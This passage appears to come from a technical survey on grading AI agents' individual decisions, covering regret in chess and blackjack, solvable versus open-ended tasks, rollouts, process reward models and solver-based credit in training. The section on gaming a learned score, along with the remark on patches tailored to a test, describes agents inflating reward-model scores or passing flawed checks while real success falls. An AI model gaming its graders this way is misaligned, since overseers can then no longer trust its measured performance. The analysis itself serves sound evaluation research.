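The models received each position as text and had to name a move without seeing a list of legal ones. Stockfish measured the centipawn loss, up to a maximum of 1,000, and an illegal move also counted as 1,000. The table gives the average loss, with the share of illegal moves in brackets:

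| Model | Familiar | Nearby | Unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8.2%) | 729 (51.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | 35 (2.2%) | 434 (17.0%) | 830 (72.0%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3.0%) | 441 (21.0%) | 838 (65.0%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12.4%) |

The GPT-5 rows come from a repeat of the analysis that used a different move notation and a shallower search and gave similar results. Claude's last figure is probably too high, because 200 of its 500 answers hit a length limit. Without those answers, its rate of illegal moves was 54.3%.

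All four rows get worse from left to right, but the unfamiliar positions also involve far more checks. The player to move was in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions and only 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check has few legal moves, so a model that overlooks the check will probably choose an illegal one. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in about 22% of the unfamiliar positions where it was in check and about 1% of the other unfamiliar positions, so its main difficulty was evidently with checks. Weaker models also struggled when they weren't in check. In those positions, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 33% in nearby positions to 52% in unfamiliar ones.

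Some of the extra centipawn loss must also come from harder positions. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing itself, lost an average of 4 centipawns in its best set and 54 in its worst, a 14-fold increase. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost about 30 times as much in unfamiliar positions as in familiar ones. The comparison is imperfect because randomly placed pieces are unfamiliar to the engine too, and nobody tested people on the same positions. Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their stronger evidence, since the rules are the same in every position.

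They also suggest that step-by-step reasoning mainly amplifies memory, because each 1,000 tokens of reasoning brought a smaller percentage improvement in unfamiliar positions. But GPT-5 used five times as many tokens there as in familiar positions, which lowers the gain per token even if the total gain is large. Reasoning cut its illegal moves from 65% to 12% in unfamiliar positions and eliminated them in nearby ones. That looks more like an ability to work out new positions, though it takes more tokens.

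The study's newest models date from February 2026 or earlier, and most ran with little or no reasoning. Gemini 4 Carbon, which is newer, rarely makes illegal moves in its rated games, but those games don't show how it would handle randomly placed pieces.

### Does an evaluator need to know the reasons?

An evaluator who cares only about performance can argue that the agent's reasoning doesn't matter. Average total regret equals the agent's shortfall against perfect play, however it chose its moves. A program that looks up every blackjack hand in a strategy table is an excellent player even though it doesn't reason at all.

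The reply is right as long as the agent will face the same mix of situations as in the test. If 1% of a test's positions were unfamiliar, Gemini 3 Flash's losses in the chess study would average about 21 centipawns. If 10% were unfamiliar, the average would be about 86. Someone who saw only the first figure would greatly underestimate the losses of an agent that often meets unfamiliar positions.

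Changing the rules has the same effect. An agent that has memorised "hit 16 against a ten" will keep hitting at a blackjack table that allows surrender, while one that calculates the value of each move will surrender.

In a game with a solver, an evaluator can test whether an agent reasoned well without asking for its reasons. The evaluator can change the rules, the opponent or the order of the options, solve the game again if necessary, and grade the agent's new decisions. This test gives better evidence than the agent's explanation because it measures what the agent does in the new situation.

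An agent's stated reasons are more useful when the evaluator can't anticipate the new situations the agent will face. The player who was 90% sure of a jack had zero regret against a frequent bluffer, but an evaluator who knew of that belief could have predicted losses against an opponent who never bluffs. This works only if the player acts on the beliefs it states. In the small models that Kingston and colleagues tested, the link between stated beliefs and actions was modest at best, and for OLMo it was no better than chance.

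## What do games have that open-ended agent tasks lack?

Grading by regret requires the value of each action, and a program can calculate those values only if the task meets six conditions:

1. The rules fix the payoff, so everyone agrees how much each final result is worth.
2. Someone can list the actions available at each step.
3. The evaluator knows what each action leads to, or the odds of each consequence.
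4. The evaluator can record the full situation at each step, including what the agent knew.
5. The task has a definite end.
6. A program can compute the best policy, or one provably close to it, in a reasonable time.

Blackjack meets all six conditions. Chess fails only the last one, and only when more than seven pieces remain. In poker, the opponent's policy is unknown, so an equilibrium has to substitute for it.

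Suppose a software company uses an agent to fix bugs, and a shop owner reports that the company's invoicing program adds the wrong tax to some invoices. The agent can read and edit the code, run tests, ask the owner questions and release a new version. This task at least partly fails every condition. Some of the failures are practical, so more data, computing power or effort would remove them, but others are failures in principle.

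### Who sets the payoff?

Suppose the agent has a patch that passes the tests. If it releases the patch now, there is a 5% chance of breaking something else. Two more hours of testing would cut that to 1%. Write $d$ for the cost of an hour's delay and $H$ for the cost of a new fault. More testing is better when

$$0.04\,H > 2d,$$

that is, when a new fault costs more than 50 hours of delay.

The shop owner can't send invoices until the repair arrives, and might put the delay at $500 an hour and a new fault at $10,000. The agent should then release the patch now, and testing has a regret of $600. The software company has thousands of other customers on the same program, so it might put a new fault at $200,000. The agent should then test, and releasing now has a regret of $7,000. The owner and the company agree about every fact, including the odds, so no further measurement can settle, even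 in principle, which grade is right. Chess players avoid this disagreement because they accept the scoring before they start.

*Bellman Language Models* shows how much depends on such figures in real software work. One of its controllers sorts failed tests at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. A failure is either a regression, caused by a code change, or an intermittent failure unrelated to the change. The controller can dismiss the failure, undo the change or hand the question to a person. The paper counts a missed regression as two hours of a developer's time, an unnecessary undo as one hour and a handover as fifteen minutes. If the chance of a regression is 10%, dismissing the failure loses an average of 12 minutes and is the best choice. If a missed regression took eight hours instead, dismissing the failure would lose an average of 48 minutes, giving it a regret of 33 minutes compared with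 a handover.

The price of running the agent adds another trade-off. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared agents on 300 tasks on live websites. Using the same browsing software, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0% of them for $1,577 and DeepSeek V3 completed 32.3% for $215. Claude Sonnet 4's 23 or so extra tasks therefore cost about $59 each, which is a low price for booking a business trip but a high one for looking up opening hours. Some comparisons involve no trade-off. GPT-5, using different software, completed more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4 for less money (42.3% for $171).

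Some people won't trade safety for any amount of speed. A solver can enforce a strict rule, such as never copying customer data outside the company, by removing the actions that break it. People still have to decide which rules are strict.

An evaluator can still choose a payoff, state it, grade by it and report which changes to the payoff would change the grade. In the patch example, the grade holds if everyone involved agrees on whether a new fault is worse than 50 hours of delay.

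### Actions, odds, records and endings

A blackjack player has at most five actions, while an edit to a program can be any text. Even edits of exactly 100 characters, using the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard, number about $10^{198}$. A grader could list them all in principle but not in practice. A grader who considers only the edits that somebody thought of will understate the regret whenever a better edit is missing from that list.

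*Bellman Language Models* measures how many of an agent's turns a solver-based controller could have written without a language model. In simulated phone support, the controller could have written 98% of Claude Opus 5.5's turns. For an agent repairing SymPy, a mathematics library, it could have written 15 to 22%, and most of those turns only reran a test that the agent had already written. The controller could not list the possible patches, and writing the patch is the hard part of the job.

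In open-ended tasks, an evaluator can work out the odds of some events but not others. They can find out what many edits do by running the code, and customers' answers to common questions recur often enough to count in old support records. But nobody can count how often this owner's accountant will object to corrected invoices, and sensible people may give different odds for such one-off events.

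A rough estimate of the odds is often enough to choose the best action. With Mozilla's failed tests and the original time assumptions, handing a change over takes the least time on average whenever the chance of a regression is between 12.5% and 75%, so an estimate of 30% leads to the same action as a true chance of 50%. Errors near those limits can change the choice, but they add little time. In one check, the controller was confident enough to undo 71 changes, of which 51 (72%, just under the upper limit) were at fault. Undoing the 71 changes took about two minutes more per failure than handing them over would have.

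An evaluator can easily record the code, the database and the agent's messages, but can't record the owner's state or return them to how they were before the agent's third question. The record also has to separate what the agent knew from what was discovered later. If the grader knows that the fault was in the rounding function, every search elsewhere looks like a waste of time. A bridge solver has the same problem when it judges a player's choices using all four hands.

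A repair has no natural end either. The patch may still fail when tax rates change in January, even if the owner has confirmed that the invoices are right. An evaluator can set a 90-day cutoff so that the repair can be scored. Any harm after day 90 then does not affect the score, so the choice of cutoff is part of how the payoff is defined.

### What the complexity results rule out

Even if the company settled all of this, a program would still have to compute the best policy. Theorists call a task a Markov decision process if the agent sees the whole situation and the odds of what comes next depend only on that situation and the chosen action. If the agent sees only clues about the situation, the task is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The repair is a POMDP because the agent can't see the cause of the fault at the start.

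Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed how much harder it is to find the best policy when information is hidden. When the agent sees everything, a program can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With hidden information and a limited number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists expect PSPACE-complete problems to need far more than polynomial time. Even after unlimited time to build tables in advance, an agent most likely couldn't follow the best policy efficiently in general.

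The difficulty comes from the number of histories. If each step brings one of ten observations, an agent that takes five steps needs an instruction for each of 11,111 possible sequences of observations. With ten actions available at each step, there are $10^{11{,}111}$ possible policies. Good algorithms don't check them one by one, but the number of histories still multiplies with each step.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that when the number of steps is unlimited, no program can decide for every such task whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. The proof also covers approximate versions of the question. It no longer applies once the evaluator sets a deadline for the task, because a program with enough time could then check every plan.

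For partially observable tasks with a deadline, fast algorithms are unlikely to guarantee, in the general case, a policy within any constant factor of the best one, according to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*.

However, these results cover whole classes of problems, including the hardest ones, and a particular problem can be easier. Kuhn poker, for example, has hidden cards, but Kuhn solved it on paper. Some large families are also easier than the general case. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) gives a method for finding near-optimal policies when each observation is informative enough about the hidden situation. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) does the same under a related condition, which a program can check in polynomial time. Quasipolynomial growth, such as $n^{\log_2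 n}$, lies between polynomial and exponential. For $n = 1{,}000$, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, compared with $10^9$ for $n^3$ and $10^{301}$ for $2^n$. So these methods are more useful as theory than as practical tools for grading a software repair.

A grader may not need to know the best policy. If the agent deletes the owner's only copy of the invoices, the grader can see that no later action will recover them and that almost any other action would have been better. This proves that the regret is large, even if no one computes its exact size. The complexity results matter most for the many decisions where two reasonable actions have similar values.

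All these theorems also take the situations, odds and payoffs as given. Unlimited computing power would therefore satisfy only the sixth condition.

### Tasks with a computable optimum

Some tasks fall between card games and customer repairs, and a program can compute the best policy for them or get close. Puzzles are the simplest of these tasks. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Eight disks take at least 255 moves. They have only 6,561 possible positions, so a program can find the shortest solution from each one. The regret of a move is the number of extra moves it causes, which is zero, one or two.

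*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 with the optimal policy for the Tower of Hanoi. The models moved further from that policy as the researchers added disks, and they often went in loops. They also started failing at smaller puzzle sizes when they moved disks one at a time with a tool than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. These models are old, and each ran only once. The study measured how far the models' choices were from the optimal ones, but not how many moves each loop wasted.

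In bandit problems, named after slot machines, the agent must also learn how good its options are. Suppose an agent has ten faults to repair, one attempt at each, and a familiar tool that works 60% of the time. A new tool either always works or never does, with equal odds. The agent should try the new tool first, which averages 7.7 repairs. Using the familiar tool once before trying the new one averages 7.5, so that choice has a regret of 0.2. Never trying the new tool averages 6. With only one fault left, the familiar tool is the right choice. These grades depend on the assumed equal odds.

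Generated games let evaluators test models on rules that no one has published answers for. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) used a program to invent two-player betting games with hidden cards, and chose 50 for a benchmark. They solved 27 of these and graded 66,306 decisions by ten models. GPT-6 Astra made a zero-regret choice 99.1% of the time. For the strongest models as a group, the share fell from 98% on the easiest third of the games to 93% on the hardest third, and for the weakest it fell from 89% to 69%. The models differed most on the hardest games, but the researchers could grade decisions in only two of those 16 because the others were too large to solve. The grades also ignore mistakes in how often a model chooses each action, and the models seldom randomised as an equilibrium player would.

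For five of the solved games, Shadarevian and colleagues also computed the best response to opponents that followed a fixed program. On a scale from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best, GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 when it could read the opponent's program (the excess is sampling error) and 0.81 when it couldn't. Part of the gap between 0.81 and 1 is unavoidable because the best response uses information the model didn't have.

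Inventory control is closer to ordinary work. In Baek, Fu and colleagues' *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), an agent repeatedly decides how much of one product to order. Each sale earns a margin $p$, and each unit left over costs $h$ to store until the next period. If deliveries arrive at once and the odds of demand never change, *SabreAgent* (2026) notes that the best policy simply maximises the current period's profit. The agent should raise its stock to the lowest level $y$ for which

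$$P(\text{demand} \le y) \ge \frac{p}{p+h}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 3, $h$ is 1 and demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. The right side is 0.75, so the agent should stock eight units. Stocking seven or nine has a regret of 0.2, and stocking five has a regret of 1.8.

Most of the 1,320 cases in Baek and colleagues' benchmark are harder, because demand shifts and deliveries arrive late or never. Exact solutions are known to be hard to find even for one product when deliveries take time and customers who find an empty shelf don't come back. On the benchmark's profit scale, a standard ordering rule scored 0.445, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494, and Gemini with the rule's recommendations scored 0.538. Later in 2026, the solved policy from *Bellman Language Models* reached 0.625 and *SabreAgent* reached 0.631, so the best possible score is at least 0.09 above 0.538. On 60 randomly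 chosen cases, Claude Opus 5.5 with the best published method scored 0.560, compared with 0.598 for the solved policy. Opus evidently could have earned more profit, but 0.598 isn't an upper limit on what it could have scored.

A solver for a simulated business usually works on a simplified version of it. The phone-support controller in *Bellman Language Models* reduces each conversation to a few facts, such as which checks remain and whether the fault is fixed. On one test of 114 support cases, its solved policy completed 90 without any language model, while Opus 5.5 completed 111 on its own. Although the solved policy is optimal for the simplified problem, it does worse than Opus on the real one, so a grader that used it would mark some of Opus's useful improvisations as errors. It would also wrongly mark some orders of the checks as errors. When Qwen3.8-27B handled the turns that the controller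 couldn't, the optimal order solved 102 cases, a random order solved 97, and the order in the company's own guide solved 103.

The error from simplifying is bounded. Suppose the solver treats two situations as the same only if each action's value differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between them. A grader that uses the average value can then misstate a regret by up to $2\varepsilon$, so it can't distinguish smaller regrets from zero. But finding $\varepsilon$ requires the exact values that the simplification was meant to avoid computing.

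### Matching an agent's steps to a recorded solution

When nobody can compute values, an easy substitute is to record a person doing the task and check whether the agent takes the same steps. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains recordings of 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, averaging 7.3 actions each. At every step, the agent sees a saved copy of the page and must choose the recorded button or field and the recorded operation. It passes a task only if it matches every step. On new tasks from familiar websites, GPT-4 matched 36.2% of the steps but only one complete task in 50.

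An agent can fail this test without making a mistake. Suppose every step it picks would work, and each has an 80% chance of matching the recorded step. Over seven steps, the agent will match the whole recording in only 21% of tasks.

Matching against recorded actions can also rank a worse agent above a better one. *GUI-Libra* (2026) considers a page with three possible actions: the recorded one, another that also works, and one that doesn't. An agent that takes the recorded action 60% of the time and the working alternative otherwise never errs but scores 60%. An agent that takes the recorded action 70% of the time and the bad one otherwise scores 70%, even though it errs 30% of the time.

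Recordings also go out of date. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated recordings. They also point out that an agent working on saved pages can't explore, so the test can't show whether it could recover from a mistake. Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and people judged whether each attempt succeeded. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61% of the tasks. This method accepts any successful route, but it grades the outcome rather than the individual decisions.

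The size of the error from matching is uncertain. *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that its agent's scores on Mind2Web rose by an average of 8% after corrections for flaws in the scoring. Some mismatches are real mistakes, however. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compares an agent that plans its whole route in advance with one that decides step by step. The planner matched the human recording on 58% of steps, and the step-by-step agent on 82%. In one case, the planner failed to switch a map to walking directions, which the task required. The agents took an average of 20 and 15 steps, respectively, where people took 8. The match rate alone doesn't show which of the extra steps were harmless detours.

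Recording more routes for each task lets a test accept more of the routes that work. For *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, several people performed each task, and the developers merged their routes wherever two reached the same screen. An agent may switch from one person's route to another's, but it still fails if it takes a working route that nobody recorded. Many tests are stricter. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) still scores agents one step at a time along a reference route.

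A better fix is to build a website for the test. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) uses artificial sites on which every click has a fixed effect, and generates a shortest route for each task. Other routes may be just as short, so it would still be unfair to grade an agent on whether it matches the generated one. But since the site's rules are known, a program could search for the shortest remaining route from any page the agent reaches. The number of steps a click wastes would then be a true regret, as in the Tower of Hanoi, if the goal is to finish in as few steps as possible.

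On live websites and in customer repairs, an evaluator can try to estimate the missing values by replaying the task many times from a given step. Replays can make up for unknown odds and a lack of computing power, but they can't settle how many hours of delay a new fault is worth. The table shows which conditions each task meets:

| Task | Agreed payoff | Listed actions | Known odds | Full record | Definite end | Computable best policy |
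| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackjack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess | Yes | Yes | No chance involved | Yes | Yes | Up to seven pieces |
| Two-player poker | Yes | Yes | For cards, not opponents | Yes | Yes | Close to equilibrium in some forms |
| Tower of Hanoi | Yes, in moves | Yes | No chance involved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small bandit problem | Yes | Yes | If stated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
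| Inventory benchmark | Yes | Yes | Estimated | Mostly | Yes | In special cases |
| Simulated phone support | Set by the evaluator | Mostly | Estimated | Yes | Yes | For a simplified version |
| Website built for testing | Set by the evaluator | Yes | No chance involved | Yes | Yes | Yes, for short tasks |
| Live website | Depends on the user | Mostly | No | Partly | Usually | No |
| Software repair for a customer | Disputed | No | Partly | Partly | Only by convention | No |

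## Can a step be graded by replaying the task from that point?

An evaluator who can't calculate the value of a step can try to measure it. For the invoicing repair, they would save a copy of the code, the database and the conversation just before the step. They would then restore the copy, make the agent take the step, and let an agent finish the task. They would repeat this many times for that step and for each alternative. The share of rollouts that succeed estimates the value of each option. The step's estimated regret is the highest share minus the share for the step the agent took.

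### The number of rollouts

Suppose one step leads to success 60% of the time and another 50% of the time. With $K$ rollouts of each, the standard error of the measured difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4+0.5\times0.5}{K}}=\frac{0.7}{\sqrt K}.$$

The true difference of 0.1 equals two standard errors when $K$ is 196, so the evaluator needs about 200 rollouts per option. Even then, the measured difference will fall below two standard errors about half the time by chance. Detecting the 0.1 difference 80% of the time takes about 400 rollouts per option, and detecting a difference of 0.02 takes thousands.

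*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing a result back to individual steps, cites a software-repair setup in which agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. For a 64-turn attempt, comparing the action taken at each turn with one alternative, at 200 rollouts per option, would take 25,600 rollouts. If each rollout used half the tokens of a full attempt, grading the attempt would take about 1.7 billion tokens.

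Comparing more alternatives adds another error, because the highest measured success rate is partly due to luck. If five options all succeed 50% of the time and each gets nine rollouts, the highest measured rate will be 69% on average. The evaluator would then report a regret of 19 points when the true regret is zero. With 200 rollouts each, the false regret is still about four points. Choosing the best option with half the rollouts and estimating its value with the other half removes this bias.

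### Who finishes the task?

Zhang shows that such a comparison is unbiased when both options start from the same restored situation and have the same continuing agent, deadline and final test. The result holds only under those conditions. In particular, it measures how good the step is when that agent continues, and the agent's continuation may be far from the best possible one.

Suppose the agent can start a thorough repair or apply a quick patch. A strong agent completes the thorough repair 90% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time, while each completes the quick patch 50% of the time. The thorough repair therefore scores 40 percentage points higher than the patch in the strong agent's rollouts, but 20 points lower in the weak agent's. Both results are correct for the agent doing the rollouts, so running more of them won't remove the disagreement.

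A step can be scored by letting each agent finish its own attempts and measuring how far the step beats that agent's average. This works for training but can't compare agents, because every agent's scores average zero, however good or bad the agent is. If both agents choose between the two repairs at random, the strong one averages 70% and its choices score +20 and −20, while the weak one averages 40% and its choices score −10 and +10.

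To compare agents, the evaluator can use one strong agent to finish everyone's rollouts. By the lemma from blackjack, each agent's scores then add up to the difference between its success rate and the strong agent's. Suppose the strong agent always chooses the thorough repair, so it succeeds 90% of the time. If a weak agent chooses the patch, it loses 40 points at that step and nothing afterwards, so it succeeds 50% of the time. If it chooses the thorough repair, it loses nothing at that step but 60 points through later mistakes, so it succeeds 30% of the time. The totals are correct, but grading with the strong agent's rollouts counts the patch as an error even though it is the weak agent's better choice. To advise the weak agent, the evaluator should let it finish its own rollouts.

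### When a task can't be restarted halfway

Restoring a saved copy of a database is easy, but an agent can't unsend an email to the shop owner. Many simulated tasks also can't be restarted from the middle. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) points out that Gym, a standard software interface for such tasks, only allows a reset to the start. The paper used mathematics problems, where the text written so far is nearly the whole situation, so a model can continue from it.

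In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) avoided restarting tasks midway by running the agent many times from the beginning and averaging the results of attempts that took the same action after the same history. This method depends on exact matches, which become rare in long tasks.

Matching histories can also be misleading when something outside the record influenced the agent. Suppose an agent restarted a server in half of its attempts, for a reason nobody logged, and every attempt succeeded. The attempts with a restart may have been ones that would fail without it, or the attempts without a restart may have been ones that would fail with it. The logs would be identical in either case, so they can't show whether restarting helps or hurts. Zhang proves this with a similar example.

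Outside services can disrupt a replay even when the evaluator can restore everything else. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use attempts, had to discard runs spoiled by anti-bot blocks, network failures and frozen programs. Discarding them is fair when the agent isn't at fault. But if one option loads pages so fast that it triggers more blocks, discarding the blocked runs hides a real drawback of that option. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical rollouts to measure how much their results vary.

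A flawed final test can do more damage, because its errors don't average out. Suppose the thorough repair really fixes the fault 70% of the time and the patch 50% of the time. If the test passes 40% of wrong repairs, the measured rates are 82% and 70%, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. If the patch is tailored to the test, so that 80% of its wrong versions pass, its measured rate is 90%. It then looks better than the thorough repair, and more rollouts would only make the evaluator more confident in that wrong ranking.

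### Predicting the value instead

A process reward model (PRM) predicts the value of a step from the record of the task. Developers need rollouts or other labels to train it, but once trained, it can score a new step without replaying the task.

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) made the training labels automatically. A language model finished each partly solved mathematics problem eight times, and they counted a step as good if any of the eight answers was right. They also marked 160 steps by hand to check such labels. The labels matched the hand marks 86% of the time with four continuations per step, but less often with more.

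The "any success" rule explains the decline. If a wrong step still leaves a 5% chance of reaching the right answer, at least one of four continuations will succeed 19% of the time, and at least one of 64 will succeed 96% of the time. Labels based on the share of successes, by contrast, got closer to the hand marks as the number of continuations grew. Larger models also produced better labels, which again shows that the labels depend on the agent that continues the task.

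The PRM helped choose among answers. DeepSeek-67B wrote 256 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the PRM picked a correct solution for 47.0% of the problems. Majority voting was correct on 45.4%, and a model that scored only whole solutions was correct on 45.3%.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the number of rollouts by using binary search to find the first error in a failed solution. The search starts in the middle. If no continuation from there succeeds, the first error is probably in the first half, so the search moves there. For 64 steps this takes about six rounds instead of 64. The search assumes that a solution can't recover from an error, which suits mathematics better than agent work. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web agent that clicks the wrong button and then presses "back".

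Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how well a predictor can replace rollouts. Their value network, a model that learns during training to predict success from any point in a solution, explained 70 to 90% of the variance in results. They then tested whether it could pick the best of five possible next steps, using 256 rollouts per step to estimate the true values. For most of training, it did little better than chance. A network can explain much of the variance just by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, but grading a step requires comparing options within one problem.

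Estimates from nine rollouts were much better than the network at picking the best step. They fell within five points of the true value 70 to 90% of the time, while the network's estimates did so at most 65% of the time. Most steps in these solutions barely changed the chance of success, and from many points the model presumably almost always succeeded or almost always failed, which would explain how so few rollouts could be this precise. At a 50% success rate, the standard error of nine rollouts is 17 points. Each round of training with rollouts took up to five times as long, but a small model matched the older method's best accuracy in a third of the time.

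Later researchers have returned to predictors because rollouts take a lot of compute. *TPPO* (2026) tries to train better value networks without extra rollouts, and *VETTA* (2026) combines credit for an agent's whole turns with credit for single tokens.

### PRMs for agents

Two separate projects share the name AgentPRM. Choudhury trained a PRM on 10,000 attempts at ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The PRM's scores then served as the reward for training a small Llama model. After three rounds, each with a newly trained PRM, the Llama model's success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 88.1%.

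Xi and colleagues argue that each agent step needs two scores: promise, the chance of eventually succeeding after the step, and progress, the change in that chance since the previous step. Their process reward model (PRM) learns both from complete attempts, by making its prediction at each step consistent with its later predictions and the final result. Labeling steps with rollouts instead took 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens and led to slightly worse agents. On WebShop, a simulated shop, agents searching with their PRM succeeded 76.0% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the PRM trained on rollouts.

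This is weak evidence against rollouts. With only 100 test instructions, the difference is within the noise. The rollout labels also used the "any success" rule with 16 rollouts per step, so a step with a 5% chance of success would be labeled fully successful more than half the time.

These results measure how much a PRM helps an agent, not how accurately it grades steps. Human labels test accuracy more directly. *SeekJudge* (2026) introduced about 5,000 labelled steps from computer-use attempts, of which only about 500 are errors. A grader that approved every step would be right 90% of the time, so *SeekJudge* measures how well graders find the errors. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) tests its step scores on the same labels before using the scores in training. But the labels only record whether a step was correct, so they can't show whether a grader gets the size of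 a regret right. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that AI judges struggle to tell neutral exploratory steps from errors, and that they generally lean towards favourable labels.

### Gaming a learned score

An agent that trains against a PRM can learn to score well with it instead of completing the task. In one of Choudhury's runs, the PRM's average score kept rising while the real success rate fell from 82% to 70%. Choudhury also trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping their disagreement would reveal the problem, but all their scores rose together and only the success rate revealed it.

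PRMs are most reliable on behaviour similar to that in their training data, so Choudhury penalised the agent for moving far from its previous policy and then retrained the PRM on new attempts. An evaluator who applies an existing PRM to a different agent has neither safeguard.

Searching against a score has the same effect without any training. Xi and colleagues used a small Qwen model to generate more and more possible actions on WebShop and kept those that a reward model rated highest. With a reward model trained to score only whole attempts, success fell from 19.5% to 8.0% as the search widened. A wider search finds more good actions but also more that the reward model overrates. With AgentPRM's scores, success rose over the same range, so a better predictor can at least delay the problem.

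If step scores are added up, an agent can raise its total by padding the attempt with easy steps. An attempt with ten easy steps scored 0.9 each and one serious error scored 0.1 gets 9.1, while an attempt with three good steps scored 0.9 each gets only 2.7. Zhang describes a method called PURE that uses the lowest step score instead, so the padded attempt gets 0.1 and the shorter one gets 0.9. Scoring each step by the change in value also works, because a step that achieves nothing scores zero.

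### Training with a solver's grades

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, used game solvers to supply those changes in value. For a position $s$, let $N(s)$ be the smallest number of moves needed to win. The credit for a move is

$$\text{credit}_t = N(s_t)-N(s_{t+1}) = 1-\text{regret}_t,$$

with regret measured in moves. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. Suppose a board is 12 moves from its solution. A move that leaves 11 earns +1, bumping into a wall earns 0, and a step in the wrong direction that leaves 13 earns −1. Pushing a box into a corner can make the board unsolvable, and CAST scores that as −12, the whole distance to the lost win. Walking back and forth gains nothing because the credits cancel.

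The usual training method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same board several times and compares each result with the group's average. Every turn in an attempt then gets the same score, including the mistakes in a win. CAST adds the solver's credit to this score:

$$\text{score}_t = \text{result compared with the group} + 0.1\times\frac{\operatorname{asinh}(\text{credit}_t)}{\text{typical size in the batch}}.$$

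The asinh function hardly changes small numbers but compresses large ones, so the corner mistake counts 3.6 times as much as a good move instead of 12 times. Dividing by the typical size puts different games on the same scale. The weight of 0.1 is small because the aim is still to win. With a much larger weight, the model improved quickly at first and then got worse.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, separately on three games. In Rush Hour, the player slides vehicles out of the way so a red car can leave the board. In Minesweeper, the player uncovers safe squares, using numbers that show how many neighbouring squares hold mines. The table gives the percentage of boards solved at the training difficulty, then at a harder level. DAPO is the same training without the solver's credit, and GiGPO compares actions taken from the same position in different attempts.

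| Model | Rush Hour | Minesweeper | Sokoban | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 1.1 / 0.5 | 4.5 / 0.4 | 44.3 / 16.8 | 16.6 / 5.9 |
| With DAPO | 32.5 / 17.4 | 29.8 / 7.3 | 71.9 / 31.3 | 44.7 / 18.7 |
| With GiGPO | 51.9 / 31.3 | 13.7 / 1.4 | 70.6 / 29.6 | 45.4 / 20.8 |
| With CAST | 64.7 / 39.5 | 44.7 / 11.0 | 77.0 / 34.8 | 62.1 / 28.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, untrained on these games | 92.6 / 85.3 | 64.6 / 55.3 | 82.5 / 51.5 | 79.9 / 64.0 |

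The comparison with DAPO is the cleanest, and CAST beat it on every game at both levels. CAST also reached DAPO's best validation score in about 50% to 60% as many training steps. The solver took less than 0.01% of the training time, so exact grades add almost no training time where a solver exists.

In Minesweeper, the credit reflects luck as well as the quality of the decision. The value of a position is the number of squares a solver would still have to uncover on that particular board. The solver has no access to the locations of the hidden mines, but its progress depends on them. An agent that uncovers a square with a 10% chance of a mine and hits one gets a heavy penalty, even if every other choice was riskier, while an agent that takes a 50% risk and survives may get positive credit. Each value is in effect a single rollout by the solver. CAST still gained 15 points over DAPO here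 because luck averages out over thousands of training moves, but it wouldn't for someone grading a single move.

Wang and colleagues also prove that their method amounts to teaching the model to imitate the solver while still pursuing wins. The proof assumes a solver that picks moves at random, with better moves more likely, and treats the credit as a measure of those probabilities. But the actual solvers give every best move a regret of zero, which under the proof's formula would mean a probability of 100%. Two equally good moves can't both have a probability of 100%, so the result is better read as an analogy than an exact description of the training.

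### A learned value network in place of the solver

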